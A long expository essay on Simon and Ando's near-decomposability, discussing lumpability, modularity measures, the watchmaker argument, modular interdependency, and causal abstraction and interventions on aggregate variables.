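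Recombination, in which offspring combine sites from two parents, makes the conditions hard to meet. If two parents differ at d of the sites that define the blocks, and each site is equally likely to come from either parent, an offspring stays in the first parent's block with probability (1/2)ᵈ. Even one difference puts half the offspring in a different block. Transitions between blocks are then about as frequent as transitions within them, whatever the fitnesses. They become infrequent only if recombination is rare.

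The rates also depend on which partners are available, so the equations are quadratic. Shpak and colleagues approximate them with linear equations near a supposed short-run equilibrium. If this approximation fails the test, the system cannot behave as Simon and Ando describe, but passing would show only that the short-run equilibrium might exist.

These populations can be aggregated exactly without any separation of time-scales. The frequencies of the variants at one group of sites can be predicted without tracking the other groups if three conditions hold: mutations at different sites are independent, each group multiplies fitness by its own factor, and the groups are statistically independent of one another in the starting population. Like weak lumpability, this kind of exactness depends on the system's starting state.

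### Self-contained levels

Rosas and colleagues use exact aggregation to explain, in general, when a system has a higher level with its own laws. Their analogy is software, where the result of adding two numbers depends on the numbers and not on the physical details of the transistors. They call an aggregate self-contained if its past predicts its future as well as the complete past of the underlying system does.

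Their criterion uses *causal states*. Two histories of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. In a Markov chain the future depends only on the present state, so two histories share a causal state whenever they end in states with identical rows in the transition matrix. Causal states always form a Markov chain, even if the original process does not.

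The main result is that a process has self-contained higher levels if and only if its causal states are strongly lumpable. The proof assumes that the statistics of the process do not change over time, that every causal state can eventually lead to every other, and that the causal states do not recur in a fixed cycle. In the altered four-state chain, all four rows of the transition matrix differ, so each state is its own causal state. These causal states are strongly lumpable into blocks A and B, so the sequence of blocks is a self-contained level.

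Predicting an aggregate may require its past values as well as its present one. Suppose a process cycles through states a, b, c and d in that order, with a and b in one block and c and d in the other. The present block does not determine the next one, so the chain is not lumpable. But the present and previous blocks together determine the exact state, so the aggregate can be predicted perfectly from its own past. Rosas and colleagues use this example to show that the lumpability of the original states is not the right test.

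Every process technically meets the condition, because one can always keep all causal states separate or merge them into one. The useful test is whether any grouping in between is lumpable. A self-contained aggregate may also be uninteresting. For example, a component that is pure noise is self-contained because neither its own past nor anything else in the system helps predict its future. Rosas and colleagues classify such a level as trivial because it has only one causal state. They also note that the causal states of a large system are difficult to estimate from data.

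The criterion is strict, and most nearly decomposable systems fail it. In the original four-state chain, the states within a block leak at different rates, so knowing which state the chain is in, and not just which block, always improves the forecast a little. The two blocks are therefore not a self-contained level, although the aggregate model tracks their totals closely once they have settled. Rosas and colleagues' theorem identifies the systems that have exact higher-level laws, but it doesn't measure how good an approximate law is.

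On the other hand, the criterion admits systems in which everything interacts strongly with everything else. One of their examples is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which n units take the values +1 and −1. The network stores several patterns of such values, and the weight between two units i and j is the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all patterns p, divided by n. The probability of each unit's next value depends on the weighted sum of all the units' present values. Let Z(p) be the overlap between the present state x and pattern p, which is the average of pᵢxᵢ over all units. The weighted sum for unit j is then

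hⱼ = Σ pⱼ Z(p), summed over the patterns.

The overlaps therefore determine the probabilities for every unit, and so for the next overlaps. With five patterns and a thousand units, the five overlaps follow an exact law of their own, even though every unit may influence every other and responds nonlinearly. Each overlap depends on all thousand units, so the overlaps do not correspond to separate blocks of units.

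## Is near-decomposability the same as modularity?

The word "modular" covers at least three properties. A network may have many links inside groups and few between them. The processes inside groups may settle much faster than those between them, as Ando and Simon's theorems describe. Or an engineer may be able to change one part without adjusting the rest. Chen and Crilly (2015), in *Modularity and Complexity*, describe this last property when they say that modular architectures let designers develop, produce and modify the parts of a system relatively independently. People who call a system modular usually have such parts in mind, like a car's engine, which a mechanic can take out and repair. Simon's theory can be misread as an account of such parts. The overlaps in a Hopfield network, for example, change according to their own law, but nobody could remove one and repair it.

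Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, describes Simon's 1962 article as interweaving four notions: complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. A system can have one of these properties without the others. The management article *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence* distinguishes modularity from near-decomposability and defines modularity as almost no interdependence between modules. By that definition, a nearly decomposable system is not modular, because the weak links between its blocks determine its long-run behavior.

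### The two watchmakers

Simon argued that complex systems tend to be hierarchies, by which he meant systems made of subsystems, which are made of smaller subsystems, down to some lowest level. His argument begins with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger piece, and joins ten larger pieces into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

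Suppose there is a chance p of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. With p = 0.01, Tempus completes only about 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora completes nine out of ten assemblies. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. The exact figure is closer to 2,000. To add n parts in a row without interruption takes, on average,

(1 − qⁿ) / (p qⁿ) steps, where q = 1 − p.

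Simon's estimate is too high because he compared the 100 parts that Tempus loses in a typical interruption with the five that Hora loses. But most of Hora's attempts are not interrupted and use all ten parts. The formula also shows how much depends on p:

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | about 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
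| 0.0001 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

When interruptions are very rare, Tempus is slightly faster, because he has no subassemblies to join.

In the biological version, parts drift together by chance and disperse again unless they reach a stable combination. Simon argued that if stable combinations exist at every level, the time to form a large system grows with the number of levels rather than the number of parts. He did not take his numbers seriously, and thought his assumptions probably understated the advantage. He concluded that, among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve".

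He made a similar point with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500.

Forty years later, Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, applied the argument to near-decomposability. He claimed that nearly decomposable systems gain fitness much faster than others under mutation, recombination and natural selection, and that this explains why all multicelled organisms seem to be nearly decomposable. The reason, which he had given in a 1996 passage quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), is that how well one component works does not depend on the detailed structure of the others. Selection can then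 improve each component separately, as the burglar sets each dial.

### What the argument assumes

The watchmaker argument explains why hierarchies appear sooner than other complex forms if stable pieces exist, but it gives no reason to expect such pieces in any particular case. It also doesn't establish near-decomposability, because a piece that is stable during assembly may interact strongly with its neighbours in the finished watch. Simon relied on separate evidence for weak coupling, such as the strengths of chemical bonds.

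None of Simon's three illustrations connects near-decomposability with faster evolution. Watson and Pollack point out in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems* that neither watchmaker has to search for anything, since both already know how the parts fit together, whereas evolution has to find combinations that work. The burglar does search, but the correct setting of each dial is independent of the others, so the system is fully decomposable and further levels of hierarchy add nothing. With 100 clicking dials, the burglar needs about 5,000 attempts whether or not each group of ten also makes a louder click when it is complete. Simon's building has weak links and several levels, but nothing in it corresponds to fitness, and thicker walls only delay the final equilibrium.

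Some simulations described in a talk at a conference on the history and philosophy of biology (ISHPSSB 2001) also count against the claim. The speakers reported that when selection acts on many genes at once, even apparently unrelated elements become tied together across the whole organism. They concluded that Simon's intuition about speed "may be misleading".

The many hierarchies that scientists have described also can't settle whether complex systems are generally hierarchic, since scientists may not notice complex systems of other kinds. Simon declined to say whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss the parts that aren't, but he thought the evolutionary argument made the first explanation "at least half the truth".

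### Newman's modularity score

In the study of networks, modularity usually refers to the density of links. Simply counting the links between groups is a poor way to find good groups, because putting all the nodes into one group leaves no links between groups at all. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, therefore compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected by chance:

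Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m), summed over all i and j in the same group.

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of links node i has, and m is the number of links in the network. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected number of links between i and j if links were placed at random while each node kept the same number of links.

Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in total, and six of them, a share of 0.857, are inside the triangles. Each triangle has half of all the link ends, so by chance half of the links would fall inside a triangle. The modularity score is the difference, 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357. Treating the whole network as one group gives a score of zero.

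The formula does not include time, so a high score does not by itself imply anything about fast and slow processes. But the score is related to such processes through a random walker who follows a randomly chosen link at each step. In the long run, the walker crosses every link equally often. The share of links inside the triangles is therefore the probability that a step keeps the walker in the same triangle, and 0.5 is the probability that two unrelated walkers are in the same triangle.

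### Markov stability

Delvenne, Yaliraki and Barahona (2008), in *Stability of graph communities across time scales*, extend this comparison from one step to any number. The *stability* of a grouping after t steps, which later work calls Markov stability, is

r(t) = P(a walker is in the same group at the start and after t steps) − P(two independent walkers are in the same group).

Their full definition takes the lowest value reached up to t, so that a group does not score well merely because walkers leave and then return. At t = 1, the score equals Newman's.

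For example, take the earlier building with two wings, four rooms and eight cubicles. Its three natural groupings have these stabilities:

| Steps | Eight cubicles | Four rooms | Two wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.747 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.275 | 0.551 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.241 | 0.476 |

The rooms score highest from steps 1 to 138, and the wings from step 139 onwards. Newman's score corresponds to the row for one step, so anyone who maximised it would find the rooms but not the wings. *Random Walks, Markov Processes and the Multiscale Modular Organization of Complex Networks* (Lambiotte, Delvenne and Barahona, 2015) reports the same kind of sequence for a network of 16 nodes with four strengths of link. As the walk lengthens, the best grouping changes from 16 single nodes to eight pairs, then four groups of four, then two groups of eight.

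Delvenne and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network, the collaborations of 379 researchers who study networks. Newman's score was highest for a division into 21 communities, but that division was best only over a short range of times, while a division into five stayed best over a much longer range. They took this as a sign that the five larger communities matter for how information spreads.

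Longer walks can also reveal a misplaced boundary. In the row of three states discussed earlier, the weaker link is between states 1 and 2. The correct grouping, which cuts that link, scores 0.444 after one step, barely more than the 0.438 of the grouping that cuts the stronger link. After 100 steps, the correct grouping scores 0.38 and the other scores 0.15.

Stability measures whether walkers stay in a group, which Yu and colleagues call retention, but doesn't directly measure whether they mix inside it. Lambiotte and colleagues, citing Simon and Ando, therefore go too far when they equate high stability with a separation of time-scales, in which probability mixes quickly inside communities and moves slowly between them. For example, the corridor of ten identical rooms has no spectral gap, yet dividing it into halves gives a one-step score of 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two equal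 groups. For the same reason, a two-way division that stays best for a very long time is not evidence of two blocks. As the walk grows longer, the best grouping of almost any network eventually has two groups, and Delvenne and colleagues call the persistence of the two-way division in their own example trivial.

The groupings at different times need not fit inside one another either. Lambiotte and colleagues give an example of a six-node network whose best grouping goes from six groups to four, then three, then two, but one of the three groups is split between the final two. Such a network has structure at several time-scales but is not a hierarchy in Simon's sense.

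The result also depends on how the walker moves. If the walker's average wait is the same at every node, nodes with many links count for more. If the wait is shorter at well-connected nodes, all nodes can count equally, and the best grouping may be different. Near-decomposability is therefore a property of the process that runs on a diagram of links, because the diagram alone has no time-scales.

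### Finding blocks that nobody has labelled

Trying every possible grouping is impractical for all but small networks, but the slow modes provide a shortcut. A right eigenvector of the transition matrix gives each state a number such that a walker's expected number after one step is λ times its present one. (The patterns of probability described earlier are left eigenvectors.) If λ is close to 1, the expected number barely changes over many steps. During those steps the walker visits all the states in its block, so these states must have nearly equal numbers.

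In the first example, of a person wandering between two rooms, the numbers for the slow mode are 1 and 0.97 for cubicles 1 and 2, and −0.72 and −0.75 for cubicles 3 and 4. Shuffling the rows and columns of the matrix would move each number with its cubicle, so the rooms would be just as easy to recognise. With more than two blocks there are several slow modes, and states in the same block have nearly the same number in every one of them. In the building with two wings, the slowest mode separates the wings and the next two separate the rooms inside each wing.

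Delvenne and colleagues show that dividing a network by the signs of its slowest eigenvector typically gives the most stable grouping at long times, provided that the eigenvalue is positive. Newman's method also uses signs, but takes them from an eigenvector of the matrix with entries Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m. He tested it on friendships in a karate club at an American university, which had split in two after a dispute in the 1970s. The signs matched the two factions exactly, and the three members with the largest entries in the eigenvector were known ringleaders. If no division scores better than chance, the method leaves the network undivided.

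However, the signs of an eigenvector's entries can't show on their own that blocks exist. In the corridor, the entries of the slowest eigenvector, from one end to the other, are 0.99, 0.89, 0.71, 0.45, 0.16, −0.16, −0.45, −0.71, −0.89 and −0.99. The signs divide the corridor in the middle, but the entries change gradually from room to room. Tight clusters of entries, together with a gap after the slow eigenvalues, are evidence of blocks.

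### Modular interdependency

Whether parts can be changed independently is a separate question from how links relate to time-scales. Watson and Pollack argue that groups with few or weak links between them may still depend strongly on one another. For example, a car's engine is complicated inside and has few connections to the rest of the car, but those connections are essential.

Their main example has four genes in two modules, with A and B in one and C and D in the other. Each gene is either high (1) or low (0). The probability that a gene will be high at the next step is the proportion of its incoming connections that come from genes that are high now. Suppose each gene has two connections from itself, two from its partner and one from each gene in the other module. The table gives the probability that neither A nor B changes at the next step.

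| State of C and D | A and B are 00 | A and B are 01 or 10 | A and B are 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The most stable state of the module containing A and B is 00 when the other module is 00, and 11 when the other module is 11. The other module therefore determines which of these two states is most stable, even though most of the connections are internal. But 01 and 10 are never the most stable, so the module's own structure still rules out half of its possible states.

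Watson and Pollack turn this into a measure. C is the number of states a module can have (four here), and C′ is the number that are best for at least one state of the rest of the system (two here). If C′ = 1, the module is *separable*, because the same state is best whatever happens elsewhere. If C′ = C, the system is non-decomposable. In between, it has *modular interdependency*. Simon's clicking safe is separable. If each dial clicked at two settings, only one of them correct, the burglar would still have to try combinations, but only 1,024 (2¹⁰) instead of 100¹⁰.

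This is consistent with Ando and Simon's theorems, which allow weak links to determine the long-run outcome, but it undermines the inference that weakly linked parts can be improved separately. Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems*, avoid that inference by defining modules in terms of behaviour, as groups that limit how far a disturbance spreads.

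Modular interdependency also matters for Simon's claim about evolution. Watson and Pollack use a fitness function that, for four genes, gives one point for each gene, two more for each half whose genes agree, and four more if all the genes agree. The strings 0000 and 1111 score 12, and 0011 scores 8. Changing any one gene of 0011 lowers the score to 6, so a population at 0011 can't reach 1111 by changing one gene at a time without losing fitness. With more genes and levels, raising the score can require changing more genes at once. Watson and Pollack report that processes relying on mutation alone can take time that grows exponentially with the number of genes.

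Recombination can cross these gaps. If a population contains both 1100 and 0011, an offspring that takes its first half from 1100 and its second half from 0011 is 1111. The time then grows only as a power of the number of genes, provided the population stays diverse and the genes of a module lie close enough together on the chromosome to be inherited together. Watson and Pollack constructed this fitness function for the purpose, so it isn't evidence of how often real organisms face such gaps. But it shows that fast evolution by mutation requires modules to be close to separable, and that having stronger links inside modules than between them is not enough.

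### Explaining a system part by part

Philosophers of science have used near-decomposability to ask when scientists can explain a system by studying its parts. According to Weinberger, William Wimsatt brought the idea into philosophical discussions of complexity in 1972, and it later guided William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's work on experimental strategies for complex systems. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2018) summarises the view they share with Simon, that systems lie on a continuum from aggregate ones, which can be completely separated into parts, to integrated ones, which cannot be separated at all. Nearly decomposable systems lie in between, close enough to the aggregate end for researchers to study components in isolation and then combine the results.

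The research strategy has two steps. *Decomposition* divides an ability of the system, such as vision, into simpler abilities, and divides the system itself into physical components. *Localization* then assigns each simpler ability to a component. Near-decomposability supports the division into components, because a component on its own behaves for a while much as it does inside the system. It supports localization much less. Courtois, for example, could analyse the processor and memory of his time-shared computer separately from the terminals, but no single component causes thrashing, which comes from a feedback loop between components.

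Schierwagen warns that one ability may be spread over many parts of the brain, and one part may contribute to several abilities. He also cites Richard Levins's objection, from around 1970, that in what Levins called evolved systems, the subsystems have developed together and it may be unclear what the relevant subsystems are. Simon expected evolution to favour separable parts, while Levins thought evolution could make parts hard to separate. Both may be right about different organisms, or different parts of one organism, so an appeal to evolution can't replace evidence about the system in question.

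Schierwagen concludes from these difficulties that cognitive scientists must give up the assumption that they can understand complex cognitive systems by taking them apart. This conclusion goes too far, because he treats the interactions between components in a nearly decomposable system as negligible, whereas Simon's theory keeps them in aggregate form. Localization can also be useful as a working hypothesis even if it fails in many cases.

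A related dispute concerns explanations that refer to the structure of a whole network. Weinberger reports that Rathkopf (2018) denies that some of these are causal or mechanistic, because they describe non-decomposable systems. But decomposability depends on the time-scale, so whether such an explanation is causal or mechanistic may depend on whether it covers the next minute or the next year.

### An attempt to measure it

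Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, tries to find nearly decomposable levels in a network of 139 industries in Guangdong, China. Each link is weighted by the amount of one industry's product that another needs for each unit of its own output. Yang sorts the weights into five classes and joins industries whose links are in the strongest class, 0.3 or more. This puts 41 of the industries into 12 groups. Yang then treats each group as a single node and repeats the step with the next class, until everything belongs to one group at the fifth level.

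Yang then calculates the effect of a 10 per cent rise in the price of farm products. In the first group, six other industries raise their prices by between 0.95 and 5.81 per cent, and the average increase for the group, including farming, is 4.47 per cent. The group passes this average on at the next level, where the average increase is 2.51 per cent, and one level higher it is 0.124 per cent. The process stops there, having affected 18 of the 139 industries.

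The method works on a matrix with no visible blocks, but it doesn't establish that the economy is nearly decomposable. Yang adjusted the boundaries between classes by trial and error until the hierarchy gave a satisfactory view of the problem, and admits that this is somewhat subjective. The boundaries are 0.3, 0.19, 0.1 and 0.06, so each is less than twice the next, while Simon and Ando's argument requires strong links to be much stronger than weak ones.

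A more basic problem is that the weights measure how much of a price increase one industry passes to another, not how fast. The calculation works through the strong links first, so it assumes the order of events expected in a nearly decomposable system. It may also exaggerate how contained the increase is, because it never reaches the weakest class of links. An industry with such a link, needing 0.05 units of farm products per unit of output, would face a direct cost increase of 0.5 per cent, five times the level at which Yang stops counting. Yang plans to collect data on the timing and size of actual price increases, which could show whether strongly linked industries adjust first.

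## What happens to an aggregate variable under intervention?

Yang calculates the effects of a rise in the price of farm products. Suppose instead that the average price in a group of six industries rises by 4 per cent. All six might have raised their prices by 4 per cent, or one might have raised its price by 24 per cent while the others left theirs unchanged. The average is the same, but that one industry's customers are much worse off in the second case. Many combinations of lower-level values usually produce the same aggregate value, so an intervention on the aggregate may have no single effect. This matters less if the lower-level differences disappear before they have had much effect.

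### Two ways to fill a block

In the original four-state chain, block A's total is 1 whether we put the walker in state 1 or state 2, so the aggregate model makes the same forecast for both interventions. But the walker can leave the block directly only from state 1, with probability 0.03 per step.

To estimate the true difference, ignore at first the small loss of probability from the block. The probability of being in state 1 is 1 for one walker and 0 for the other. The block's internal mode multiplies this difference by 0.4 at each step, so it goes from 1 to 0.4, 0.16 and so on. At every step, 3 per cent of the probability in state 1 leaves the block. By the time the block has settled, the walker who started in state 1 is therefore more likely to have left by

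0.03 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = 0.03 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.05.

The exact totals in block A are close to this estimate:

| Step | Started in state 1 | Started in state 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.994 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.932 | 0.977 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.043 |
| 25 | 0.805 | 0.830 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.012 |
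| 100 | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.003 |

The difference peaks at 0.045 after four steps. Both totals then fall, and the difference between them shrinks at the slow mode's rate, about 3 per cent per step.

More generally, if the exit probabilities of a block's two states differ by d, and the block's internal mode has eigenvalue μ, the gap is about d/(1 − μ). The ambiguity is therefore small when the coupling is weak relative to how fast the block settles. Making the crossing entries ten times smaller reduces the estimate to 0.005. In Yu and colleagues' slow-settling chain, where d is 0.01 and μ is 0.998, the formula gives 5, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The estimate fails there because probability leaves the block before the block settles, though the true gap is still large.

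All this assumes that whoever intervenes then leaves the walker alone. Returning the walker to state 1 after every step prevents the block from settling and gives the walker a 95 per cent chance of leaving A within 100 steps. A walker who is always returned to state 2 never leaves. The aggregate rate of 0.01 per step implies a 63 per cent chance in both cases.

### Total cholesterol

Sometimes waiting does not help. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), give an example with two kinds of cholesterol. LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease and HDL cholesterol protects against it. Their made-up figures for the probability of heart disease are:

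| | LDL low | LDL high |
|---|---|---|
| **HDL low** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **HDL high** | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Total cholesterol is "medium" when one kind is high and the other low. Setting the total to medium therefore produces a risk of 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is, compared with 0.48 in the whole population. An observational study would find a risk of 0.61 among people who already have a medium total, because high LDL is more common than high HDL in this population, but neither way of setting the total to medium produces that risk. A randomised trial would measure the effect of whichever diet or drug it used, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that researchers could not tell from its results how much depended on that choice.

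They call the example hypothetical, but Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) present it in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* as something that happened, saying that trials of different diets came to opposite conclusions about cholesterol and heart disease.

The two kinds of cholesterol differ from states 1 and 2 because nothing in the example restores a fixed ratio between them. Each kind continues to have its own effect for as long as its level lasts. If the body restored the ratio within days, and heart disease took decades to develop, total cholesterol would behave much like the total of a block.

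An aggregate can also have a definite effect on one outcome but not on another. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol give a heart-disease risk of 0.3, so the total's effect on heart disease is unambiguous. But HDL also causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on whether it is reached with high or low HDL.

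One remedy is to specify which component changes when the total does. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) treats the total as a sum of three kinds of cholesterol, each with its own equation. Raising the total while all three equations hold is a contradiction, so the modeller has to disconnect at least one. If the modeller disconnects only the equation for LDL, the whole increase is in LDL. Leaving out the components can be worse. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers models with only two variables, total cholesterol and heart disease. The two are correlated, so the model needs an arrow between them, but for certain interventions on their average levels an arrow in either direction gives wrong predictions.

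### The bathtub

Time also affects which variables count as causes. In 1953 Simon proposed finding the causal order of variables from the order in which one can solve their equations. For example, the equation relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas doesn't specify which of them is the effect. But if a rigid container fixes the volume and a heat bath fixes the temperature, one needs both values to calculate the pressure, so volume and temperature are its causes. The method works only if each equation represents a separate mechanism, which is itself a causal assumption.

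Iwasaki applied the method in 1988 to a bathtub with an open drain and a running tap, an example that Iwasaki and Simon used again in *Causality and Model Abstraction* (1994). The tap and the size of the drain opening are under outside control. When the water level is steady, three more equations hold:

- outflow = drain opening × pressure at the bottom
- amount of water = a constant × pressure
- outflow = inflow

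The inflow determines the outflow. The outflow and the drain opening then determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the amount of water. The causal order therefore runs from inflow to outflow to pressure to amount. This looks backwards, since one would expect more water to cause more pressure and more pressure to cause more outflow.

The order makes sense because the equations describe only the steady state. Suppose 10 litres flow into the tub per minute and a tenth of the water drains out per minute, so the tub holds a steady 100 litres. Doubling the drain opening raises the outflow to 20 litres per minute at first. Ten minutes later the tub holds 57 litres and the outflow is down to 11.4 litres per minute. Eventually the tub settles at 50 litres and the outflow returns to 10 litres per minute. In the long run, the drain opening affects the pressure and the amount of water but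 not the outflow.

To describe the bathtub before it reaches a steady state, Iwasaki replaces the last equation with

rate of change of the amount = inflow − outflow.

In the dynamic model, the amount of water at any moment depends on its past, so one can't calculate it from the present values of the other variables. It comes first in the causal order, followed by pressure and outflow, and inflow and outflow determine how it changes next. The amount of water is therefore a cause of pressure in this model, although it is an effect of pressure in the equilibrium model.

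The dynamic model still treats pressure and outflow as adjusting instantly, because they respond much faster than the water level. Iwasaki calls this step *equilibrating* a variable. The opposite step, *exogenizing*, treats a variable as independent of the others because it responds to them too slowly to matter. In Simon and Ando's terms, a modeler equilibrates the variables within a block after T1 and exogenizes the other blocks until T2.

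Equilibrating variables in the wrong order can produce contradictory equations. Equilibrating a variable is always safe if its rate of change depends on its own level. The amount of water changes at a rate that depends only on the inflow and outflow, not on the amount itself, so one can't treat it as settled while the outflow is still adjusting.

In the equilibrium model of the tub, the arrow from outflow to pressure does not reliably show what an intervention on outflow would do. If a pump takes out 12 litres per minute while 10 flow in, the tub empties, so there is no steady pressure for the model to predict. Weinberger notes that it remains puzzling whether one can manipulate outflow and pressure independently at equilibrium, but does not pursue the question.

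### Causes relative to a time-scale

Weinberger argues from such models that causal descriptions in general are relative to a time-scale, even when they don't mention time. One example, from Simon and Nicholas Rescher, is the effect of rainfall on the wheat harvest. Over a few years, rainfall affects the harvest but not the other way round. Over a century, farming also affects the climate. A model in which rainfall has no causes among the other variables is therefore a short-run model of a larger system.

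A causal model depends on assumptions about which variables are *exogenous*, meaning that nothing else in the model determines them, and about which groups of variables are independent of each other. In a nearly decomposable system, both kinds of assumption can hold over a short period and fail over a long one. Weinberger argues that even a very detailed model would depend on the time scale in this way, because every causal model relies on assumptions about exogeneity and independence.

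This is convincing as a claim about which arrows to draw, but it matters less for predicting the effect of a given intervention. In both bathtub models, widening the drain leaves the long-run outflow at 10 litres per minute, and only the dynamic model describes the first few minutes. Once we specify the intervention and the time at which we want to know its effect, the choice between the models no longer changes the answer.

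Weinberger also holds that dynamic causal models work by treating a system as nearly decomposable. In the bathtub, the inflow forms one subsystem, and the depth, pressure, drain and outflow form the other. The second subsystem does not affect the inflow, so the example resembles Fisher and Ando's systems with one-way influence more than Simon's building.

Weinberger leaves two further questions open. The inflow and outflow affect the tub's later state only through their difference, and the first question is whether such an aggregate influence is causal. The second is whether every exogenous variable belongs to some larger system that the modeller has left out. If so, that would support the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that a closed deterministic system, which has nothing outside it, contains no asymmetric causal relations. Mathias Frisch denies that causal models need a larger system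 around them.

### Causal abstraction

The examples so far all compare a detailed causal model with a coarse one. Rubenstein and colleagues gave a general definition of when two such models agree. It has three parts:

- A *value map* τ turns each state of the detailed model L into a state of the coarse model H. For the four-state chain, it adds up the probabilities in each block.
- An *intervention map* ω assigns an intervention on H to each intervention i that the modeller allows on L.
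- *Consistency* requires that, for every allowed intervention i, τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

If the models involve chance, the last equation compares probability distributions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes it as requiring that intervening on the detailed model and then aggregating give the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the coarse model. Total cholesterol fails this test. Both ways of reaching a medium total correspond to the same coarse intervention, but they lead to risks of 0.1 and 0.8, and a coarse model can predict only one of them.

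Rubenstein and colleagues add two conditions on the intervention map. Every intervention on the coarse model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that someone could in principle carry it out. And if one detailed intervention only adds settings to another, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts. Otherwise, adding a setting at the detailed level might correspond to removing one at the coarse level.

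Beckers and Halpern found this definition too permissive. For example, two unrelated models can each count as a coarse version of the other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. They therefore derive the intervention map from the value map. A detailed intervention sets a coarse variable to y only if the detailed states it leaves possible correspond exactly to the coarse states in which that variable is y. Holding one cubicle at 25 degrees is not an intervention on the room's average temperature, because the other cubicles can still vary.

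In a *constructive* abstraction, each coarse variable stands for its own separate group of detailed variables, as a block total does. The overlaps in a Hopfield network don't fit this pattern, because each depends on every unit. Beckers and Halpern cite Iwasaki and Simon for clustering variables this way, but warn against replacing variables with their sum if different combinations of values with the same sum have different effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces the idea of abstracting by ignoring low-level distinctions partly to Simon and Ando.

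Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can satisfy the definition exactly. Suppose that n variables W affect m variables Z linearly, and that every W has the same total effect, a, on all the Zs together. In the form given by Beckers and Halpern, the averages then obey

average of Z = (an/m) × average of W + noise,

however one distributes a change in the average among the Ws. The condition is a causal counterpart of lumpability.

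A second theorem covers equilibrium models. If a linear process brings any two states closer together at every step, a model of its equilibrium values is exactly right for interventions that hold variables fixed for all time. The theorem doesn't cover one-time interventions, such as emptying a bucket into a bathtub. The bathtub doesn't meet the condition anyway, because if the inflow and outflow are fixed, the difference in the amount of water between two tubs never shrinks.

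### What a block total supports

Most nearly decomposable systems can satisfy the consistency equation only approximately. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures the error as the greatest distance between the results of the two routes, over all allowed interventions and background conditions. If this distance is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α.

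Suppose an intervention on the four-state chain can put the walker anywhere in either block once, after which the chain is left alone. The aggregate matrix then predicts the total in A to within about 0.03 at every later step. The error is largest when the walker starts in state 1, where the forecast after four steps is 0.962 and the true value is 0.932. With coupling ten times weaker, the error falls to about 0.003. By contrast, any single prediction of heart disease risk at a medium total cholesterol is off by at least 0.35 in one of the two cases.

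A worst-case measure can be too strict if some ways of carrying out an intervention are very unlikely. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit. One could reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost certainly spread the warmth fairly evenly. They therefore also define an average error, weighted by how likely each way of carrying out the intervention is. In the chain, a method that puts the walker in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 two thirds of the time matches the block's settled proportions. The true total after six steps is then 0.9445, and the forecast is 0.9443.

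A Simon–Ando aggregate thus remains valid under interventions that change how much a block contains, as long as the block can settle afterwards. It also remains valid under small changes to the links between blocks. Halving the exit probability of state 1, for example, halves the aggregate rate from A to B. But the aggregate does not cover interventions that keep disturbing a block. Nor does it cover changes to the mechanisms inside a block, unless the analyst solves the block again. If the probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the walker in A spends half the time in state 1 instead of a third. The aggregate rate then rises from 0.010 to 0.015, although no link between the blocks has changed.

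### Testing measures of abstraction

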